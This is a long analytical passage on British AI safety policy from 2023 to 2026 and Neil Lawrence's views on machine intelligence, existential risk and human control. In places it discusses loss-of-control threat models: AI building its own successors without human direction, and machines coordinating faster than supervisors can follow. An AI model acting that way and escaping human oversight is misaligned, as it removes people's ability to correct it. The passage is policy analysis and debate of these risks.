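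Following the government's risk register, the members defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They judged one unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and they were troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. They called for compulsory safety tests of the riskiest models, because "relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve". That proposal went further than anything Lawrence had proposed at the hearing.

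They considered existential risk exaggerated, and judged it almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The evidence they cited for the ten-year judgement does not support much confidence in it. Stuart Russell had told them that language models lacked abilities such as long-term planning, but that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to supply them. In some surveys, people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

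The committee thought government attention had shifted "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It asked ministers to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the new institute. The argument about market power continued after the government responded. According to Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back in May 2024 to stress the risks of limited competition and regulatory capture.

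### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The government allocated the new institute £100 million over two years and about £400 million up to 2030, more than Lawrence's comparison had implied. Its remit narrowed again in February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

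Hogarth, still the chair, said the focus had been on security from the start, but in 2023 he had told the Lords that his recruits would help the state assess "all kinds of risks". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the objections, including some from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had made a similar complaint about the summit's first agenda. Baroness Harding's doubts about the Taskforce's breadth look justified.

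The institute also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which partly met a request Lawrence had made 17 months earlier. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the partnership in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, warning that frontier models had security weaknesses that made them risky for defence work.

Hogarth's decision to build a specialist team has worked well by most measures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled staff despite lower pay than in industry. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute still has no legal power to access a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that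 its access has come under threat. Lawrence's fear about large firms applies more directly now than it did in 2023, because a regulator that needs a company's permission to examine its models has reason to avoid offending it.

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrower gap makes permanent control by a few developers of closed models less likely, as Lawrence would have wished. It also means a dangerous ability in a closed model may be available to anyone within months, which was Hogarth's worry.

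By late 2026 loss of control was a central concern of British policy. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told him that nobody knew how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, while companies were already using AI to develop new models. The Lords committee had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding of the technology grew, but it had not declined among the government's own specialists.

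Burnham responded the next day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and warned of AI that could build its successors without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, a position close to Lawrence's answer to Schmidt.

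A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions gave the announcement some urgency. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. If so, Hogarth had been right to put cyber risks first. Lawrence's point about absorptive capacity also gains some support, since the Prime Minister had to order a rapid review of every department's defences three years after the government had begun assembling experts at the centre. The support is limited because the institute's main job was to test models, not to protect departments' computers.

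The autumn Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Before making his call, Burnham had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research. Unlike ministers in early 2023, he could compare their answers with advice from the government's own researchers. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but did not announce a power to make them accept it.

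## The argument in Lawrence's talks, book and interviews, 2023 to 2026

Lawrence's letter and his Lords evidence dealt mainly with policy. He had explained the view of intelligence behind them on 2 May 2023, in a public lecture at the University of Oxford called "Regaining Control of Artificial Intelligence". The lecture took place between the pause letter and the extinction statement, but Lawrence did not mention the pause letter or human extinction. He had chosen the title before either text existed, for a lecture planned a year earlier that he rescheduled after catching COVID.

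### The embodiment factor

To show why machine intelligence differs from human intelligence, Lawrence began with the speed of communication. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the result of a fair coin toss. A person talking at a good pace conveys about 2,000 bits a minute, while a computer on a fast connection sends 60 billion. Brains have the advantage in computation. By the best estimates Lawrence could find, simulating a brain would take about a billion billion calculations a second, and an ordinary computer performs about 100 billion.

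The embodiment factor combines these figures into the time an agent would need to communicate one second of its own computation. Lawrence put it at 5 billion years for a person and 20 minutes for a computer. The time in minutes is the number of calculations in one second, multiplied by the bits needed to report each one and divided by the bits sent per minute. Lawrence did not say how many bits he allowed for each calculation, and the table starts from one.

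| | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits communicated per minute | 2,000 | 60 billion |
| Calculations per second | 1 billion billion | 100 billion |
| Time needed at one bit per calculation | about 950 million years | 100 seconds |
| Time Lawrence stated | 5 billion years | 20 minutes |
| Bits per calculation that would give his figure | about 5 | 12 |

In the lecture Lawrence first said "a billion years", which is what one bit per calculation gives, and then changed it to 5 billion. No single number of bits per calculation produces both of his stated times. Eight bits, or one byte, comes closest, giving 7.6 billion years and 13 minutes. The mismatch hardly weakens the argument, because on any of these figures the person's factor is more than 100 trillion times the computer's.

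It is less clear what the number measures. People can share a thought without reporting every event in their brain, and Lawrence acknowledged that neither people nor computers can access all of their own computation. The ordinary computer in his comparison is also much weaker than the hardware that runs large language models. The embodiment factor works best as an illustration of how little people can say compared with what goes on in their heads.

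Lawrence argued that people can communicate with so few bits because they share a culture and can guess what others mean. The six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" contains about 72 bits, yet a reader can imagine how it felt to place the advertisement. The same habit of guessing, he thought, leads people to read too much into statistics and to treat cats, cars and computers as if they were human. People now get most of the data about their world through machines, which social media companies had already used to work out what holds a user's attention. Lawrence expected machines that talk to exploit the habit much further.

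### The smarter human and the question of danger

Lawrence suspected that people asked what they wanted from AI would say a smarter human, much as Henry Ford supposedly said his customers would have asked for a faster horse. He thought the request made little sense, because a human being is "defined by constraints, not by capabilities". People came to rely on shared culture and on guesses about other minds because they could not send each other their thoughts directly. Computers never had that constraint, so making them more capable does not turn them into better people. He concluded that machines can assist people but can never replace them, and should never be allowed to.

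This is a good reason to be wary of ranking people and machines on one scale. It has very little bearing on danger, because a system need not resemble a person to cause great harm. A virus has no culture or inner life, yet it can kill millions. An AI system could be skilled enough to break into power networks or help someone design a pathogen without understanding what it is like to lose a child. Lawrence's own numbers could even add to the worry, since machines that exchange information 30 million times faster than people do might coordinate too fast for any human supervisor to follow.

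Lawrence described machine intelligence in the lecture as "quite alien to ours", and took the difference as a reason why AI cannot take a person's place. Geoffrey Hinton used almost the same word three years later, but took the difference as a reason to contain AI. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to do this.

There is also a tension between "can never" and "should never be allowed to", because something impossible does not need to be forbidden. Lawrence probably meant that a machine cannot do everything a human judge or teacher does, but that an employer or a government might still give it the job. Someone would then have to enforce the prohibition, which again raises the question of who controls the companies and their systems.

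### People at the edge of society

Lawrence spent much more of the lecture on who would lose from AI. From 2015 to 2017 he had served on a Royal Society working group on machine learning, which often discussed the future of the professions. At one of its meetings, about a week after the Brexit referendum, a member of parliament bet that nobody in the room had voted to leave. Lawrence thought the MP was probably right, and that this was the problem. People who felt shut out of decisions had voted for Brexit, and the experts were now discussing what AI would do to people like themselves.

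He compared the effect to a coin pusher, the fairground machine in which a player drops a coin onto a moving shelf to push others over the edge. The coins that fall are the ones already at the edge, not the one just dropped. Lawrence thought educated professionals would have to change how they work, but he expected most of them to cope. He was more worried about people nearer the edge, such as a taxi driver he had met in Lancaster who had taken up driving after a series of other jobs.

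The comparison is about how harm spreads through a society, and it holds whether or not AI ever threatens everyone. But it assumes that professionals will keep their advantage. If AI systems become better than lawyers or programmers at most of their work, education may protect them less than Lawrence expected. Extinction would not follow the pattern, because it would kill everyone.

The working group had also asked the public what it wanted, through small discussion groups run by the polling company Ipsos MORI. Participants saw the greatest promise in health, where they liked the idea of machines giving carers more time with patients but feared a loss of human contact. They thought machine learning could help the police but might stereotype individuals, and they worried that tailored education could fix a child's path too early. Art and poetry was the only use they saw no point in. Lawrence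 observed that the field had since made the most progress in imitating this kind of human work, and gave as an example a speech ChatGPT had written in the voice of Shakespeare's Mercutio. Nurses, meanwhile, were spending more time with computers, which he blamed on designers who imposed systems from the centre without asking nurses what they needed.

He was still using the example 18 months later. ai@cam's *Neil Lawrence* (2024) quotes a *Financial Times* article in which he called for innovation policy that follows public dialogue and for tools that free nurses to be with patients.

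### Trust, fairness and the proving ground

Lawrence's case for keeping people in charge of important decisions began with fairness. A university can admit students by a fixed rule, such as a minimum grade, which everyone understands but ignores what an applicant has had to overcome. Or it can weigh each person's history, which is fairer to the individual but harder for anyone else to check. Lawrence thought either approach would be dystopian if taken to its extreme. His solution was a committee of well-trained people following a clear procedure. Applicants accept such a committee because they have some intuition about how other people judge, but none about a machine that performs complicated calculations on their records.

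Lawrence took a further reason from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that rights depend on duties, and that constant scoring and measurement wear away the professional duty that made people trustworthy. When Lawrence interviewed her for the Royal Society, he asked whether people could trust a machine, and she said they could not. A machine has no position in society to lose and so, on Lawrence's reading, cannot take on a duty. He concluded that decisions with serious consequences for people must always have humans "in the loop".

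A person overseeing an automated system can still end up approving whatever it does. Lawrence's best idea was about how to prevent that, and it drew on the history of aircraft design. In the years around the Second World War, test pilots at the US government's Langley laboratory would report that an aircraft flew well or "like a brick", which was little help to designers. The engineer Robert Gilruth turned these impressions into measurements. For example, ten pounds of pressure on the stick should roll a fighter at a certain rate and a bomber more slowly, and the aircraft should shudder before a stall to warn the pilot. The same group later worked on spacecraft. When Neil Armstrong moved the stick on an Apollo mission, a computer fired the thrusters, but he still controlled everything he cared about.

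Engineers took less than 40 years to characterise the control stick. People now control computers by talking to them, and Lawrence said almost nobody had measured how these computers might manipulate a user or how they should express uncertainty. He wanted the equivalent of a proving ground, where researchers could study models as people actually use them.

This part of the lecture comes closest to the concerns behind the spring warnings. The pause letter's signatories wanted outside experts to audit AI systems, and a proving ground would add users' behaviour to those audits. But the Apollo computer could only pursue the pilot's intentions. Nobody can yet guarantee that of an AI model, as the AI Security Institute's directors warned, and without that guarantee well-designed controls are of limited use.

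### The talks before and after the summit

Lawrence had been developing this argument since at least 2017, when he published a paper on human and machine intelligence. In April 2023, he and Montgomery combined the embodiment factor, the coin pusher, O'Neill and data trusts in *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, a set of slides for a Cambridge audience. They did not mention the pause letter, published a few weeks earlier. Lawrence combined much the same material at Oxford a few weeks later.

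In July, a month after his letter to the minister, Lawrence gave a summer school talk, *What is the Future for Probability in the Era of Generative AI?* He used a new term for a large language model, the "human-analogue machine", and listed a danger that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had described that year, "counterfeit people", meaning machines that pass as human. Nine days before the Bletchley summit, Lawrence (2023) gave a talk to a student science society, *The Atomic Human*, in which he again used the embodiment table and discussed automated decisions about medical treatment.

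Lawrence and Montgomery reused their title in June 2024 and added a passage from the philosopher Karl Popper urging readers to "break with the habit of deference to great men". Lawrence showed the same passage to teachers in July 2025, in *Preserving the Human in the Age of AI*. By then he had also raised the computer's communication rate to 600 billion bits a minute, or 300 million times a person's. In a July 2026 talk to the Bedford Skeptics, Lawrence (2026) added the example of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who became almost completely paralysed and dictated a memoir by winking, at about six bits a minute. The slides give Bauby an embodiment factor of 15 trillion years, but scaling up from the 5 billion years for ordinary speech gives about 1.7 trillion.

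Lawrence's slides from July 2023 and June 2024 do not mention the pause letter, the extinction statement or the summit, though he may have discussed them aloud. The core of his argument is older than the warnings, and he changed it little in response to them. His main addition in 2023, the human-analogue machine, was a reaction to the technology.

Before digital computers took over, engineers built analogue computers, in which a physical quantity stood for the thing they wanted to study. One, the MONIAC, used flowing water to model money moving through an economy. Lawrence thinks that training a language model to predict words across a vast amount of human writing similarly makes some of the machine's internal states correspond to human concepts, including ones that nobody can define, such as beauty. People can then control a computer in ordinary language, without a software engineer in between.

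The idea fits poorly with the Oxford lecture, where Lawrence argued that shared culture lets people say so much in so few bits and sets them apart from machines. If a language model has absorbed a working copy of that culture, it can use the baby-shoes story too, and at a computer's speed. Lawrence can still reply that the model has never lost anyone, but the copy may be enough to persuade or deceive people.

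### *The Atomic Human* and general intelligence

In *The Atomic Human*, the book that grew out of these talks, Lawrence (2024) asks whether anything human is left once machines have taken over one ability after another. The title refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought that repeatedly cutting matter would eventually leave a piece that could not be cut. Lawrence finds the human equivalent of that piece in human limitations. In the early chapters, Bletchley Park appears as the Allies' wartime intelligence centre, and he refers to the 2023 debate only in general terms, as "international conversations around controlling superintelligent machines".

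Lawrence rejects the theory behind the debate. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Lawrence calls superintelligence "a distraction". He calls the singularity "hooey". The futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised that idea, a moment when machines become able to design their own successors and improve beyond human control. Lawrence argues that Bostrom and Kurzweil treat intelligence as a single quantity. He compares it instead to Top Trumps, a children's card game in which players compare vehicles by category. A Ferrari beats a Ford Transit van on speed but loses to it on carrying capacity. He says people can rank decisions when they know the task, but can't rank the decision-makers in general.

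Lawrence made the same point to the technology writer John Koetsier, in *AGI*, when he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "kind of nonsense". He compared it to an artificial general vehicle, which would have to be a bicycle, a pickup truck and a spy plane at once. In living things and machines, strengths come with weaknesses, so a good planner may be a poor improviser. He also traced the idea of general intelligence to the psychologist Charles Spearman and the eugenics movement. That history is a reason to handle the concept carefully, but it doesn't establish what a machine will be able to do.

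The card game is a good answer to the idea that a single score captures a mind, but Bostrom's definition only requires a system that beats people in nearly every category. Lawrence admits that a card that wins in nearly every category is imaginable, since he and his school friends made some, but he thinks trade-offs rule it out in reality. They do for vehicles, because a van's extra load makes it slower. Software faces looser limits, since one company can run a chess program and a translator in the same data centre and let a third program choose between them. The system also only has to beat people, not every other possible machine. A modern lorry is worse than a Ferrari at racing but better than a horse and cart at almost everything people used carts for.

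Lawrence adds that the singularity, to the extent that it will ever happen, "already has happened", because engineers have long used one generation of computers to build the next. This concedes that computers help build better computers, but people directed that process throughout, and the worry in 2026 is about AI systems that carry out more and more of it themselves. His remark that none of the systems he has built "has expressed any ill will towards me" is also weak reassurance. He was writing about tools for delivering parcels and designing racing cars, and a system without ill will can still do damage if it pursues a badly specified goal.

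Lawrence is more worried about the owners. In an earlier *Guardian* article, *Beware the rise of the digital oligarchy*, he recalled the Bank of St George, which grew so rich that it governed territories on behalf of the Republic of Genoa, and argued that accumulated data now confers power as accumulated capital once did. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, highlights the same theme in his book, along with "System Zero", his name for automated systems that use people's data to guess what they want and narrow what they see.

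### Existential risk in the later interviews

Lawrence's fullest direct comment on existential risk also comes from the conversation with Koetsier, after a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024. He did not name the pause letter or the summit. He said the idea of existential risk "conflates two things, power asymmetries and automated decision making". People imagine an extremely powerful entity that makes decisions without human involvement. Lawrence thought a great imbalance of power was already harmful, and that the fragility it creates would overwhelm society before any "technical existential risk" arrived.

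He illustrated the fragility with British elms, many of which are near-identical copies of one another, so they spread quickly and then die together when a disease arrives. Software companies likewise find it cheapest to sell one product to everyone, so a single fault can cause failures everywhere. He wanted many more suppliers, so that a teacher in Quebec could build a tool for French-speaking pupils without waiting for Google to take an interest. He therefore considered the British law on competition in digital markets more important than the measures that made headlines. He said that a central group of thinkers who worry about what might go wrong "never works" unless it looks outwards to the doctors, teachers and security staff who will use the systems.

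This goes further than Lawrence's June 2023 letter, which warned only against simplistic narratives. He now had an explanation of why the idea misleads people. But people can fear a danger that involves both concentrated power and automated decisions without confusing the two. Together they could produce something worse than either, and that combination is much of what the signatories feared. An earlier disaster also does not rule out a later one. AI development continued after the CrowdStrike failure, which did great damage.

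Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about why experts disagree on this subject, sees the danger differently. He thinks it comes from the raw power that superintelligence would confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He also thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Lawrence partly fits that description. He takes power seriously, but mostly as something a few companies hoard. If the danger is that many people could build a biological weapon, a market with more suppliers would not remove it and might make it worse.

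Lawrence also compared AI to the steam engine. James Watt worried that a boiler might explode and could not have known what burning coal would do to the climate. In the same way, Lawrence said, people may damage their culture by handing too many decisions to machines that do not understand it. This thoughtful warning about slow harm also counts against his confidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe, since Watt was an expert on the steam engine and still missed its largest danger.

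In *Skin in the game*, a podcast by the investment firm Hg, Lawrence developed the point about accountability. He argued that it means something when people stand behind a decision because they can die, lose their reputation or suffer betrayal. When his AI coding tool listed "AI Assistants" as the author of a plan, he objected because he would have to answer for any mistakes, even though the tool had written most of the code. This is a strong argument for keeping a named person responsible for a medical or legal decision. It also implies that the usual ways of restraining powerful people, such as disgrace and punishment, would not work on a machine, which is a reason to worry about giving machines power.

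Lawrence was harsher about the people who predict superintelligence, calling them "extremely intelligent" but naive and "stupid". He said that almost nobody in his research community believed in it, and that technology executives promoted it to protect businesses that were "ripe for disruption". But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the 2023 warnings, so it is hard to present serious concern about very powerful AI as an outsiders' view. Lawrence has a commercial interest too, as co-founder and chief scientist of Trent AI. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, published *Interview Neil Lawrence* to promote a European frontier AI initiative. In it, he complained that people focused on "simplistic ideas like an AI race" had talked Europe out of relevance. He also said that building general-purpose models brings "tremendous responsibility", because the law will lag behind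 their effects.

British institutions still consult him on the subject. The Health Foundation invited him onto the podcast episode *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (late September 2026) to discuss how worried people should be after "a slew of doomsday headlines".

### Interpolation and the results of 2026

Lawrence made a more directly testable claim in the Oxford lecture, that ChatGPT and similar models only interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between examples they have already seen. He compared them to the weather forecasters before D-Day, who estimated conditions between weather stations. The Germans had few readings from the west, where the weather was coming from. Modern forecasters can extrapolate several days ahead because they use equations for how air moves. Lawrence argued that a language model has no such equations for society, so it cannot work out what people will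 do with a new tool until they have it. He concluded that people using the tool will always be ahead of the tool alone.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Nobody had the answer before, so the model could not have learned it from existing text. If interpolation means staying within what people already know, the claim that models only interpolate is false. Lawrence could say that the proof lies between known ideas in an abstract space the model has learned. But if that kind of interpolation can settle an 80-year-old problem, describing a model as "only" interpolating doesn't establish what it cannot do.

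Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Gowers had always been more anxious about climate change. But he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be about AI, and thought that with such high stakes many people should be trying to find out.

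A weaker version of Lawrence's claim has better support. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, which gives a model a definite goal, while a research project also requires someone to judge which questions matter. Lawrence has always seen that kind of judgement as the human contribution.

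His point about society also still holds, because even a model that can settle a conjecture has no data on how people will respond to the next model. Neither limit offers much protection against the dangers that worried the signatories in 2023. An attacker can do great damage with known techniques, and a system that never produces an original idea could still use them faster and on a larger scale than any person.
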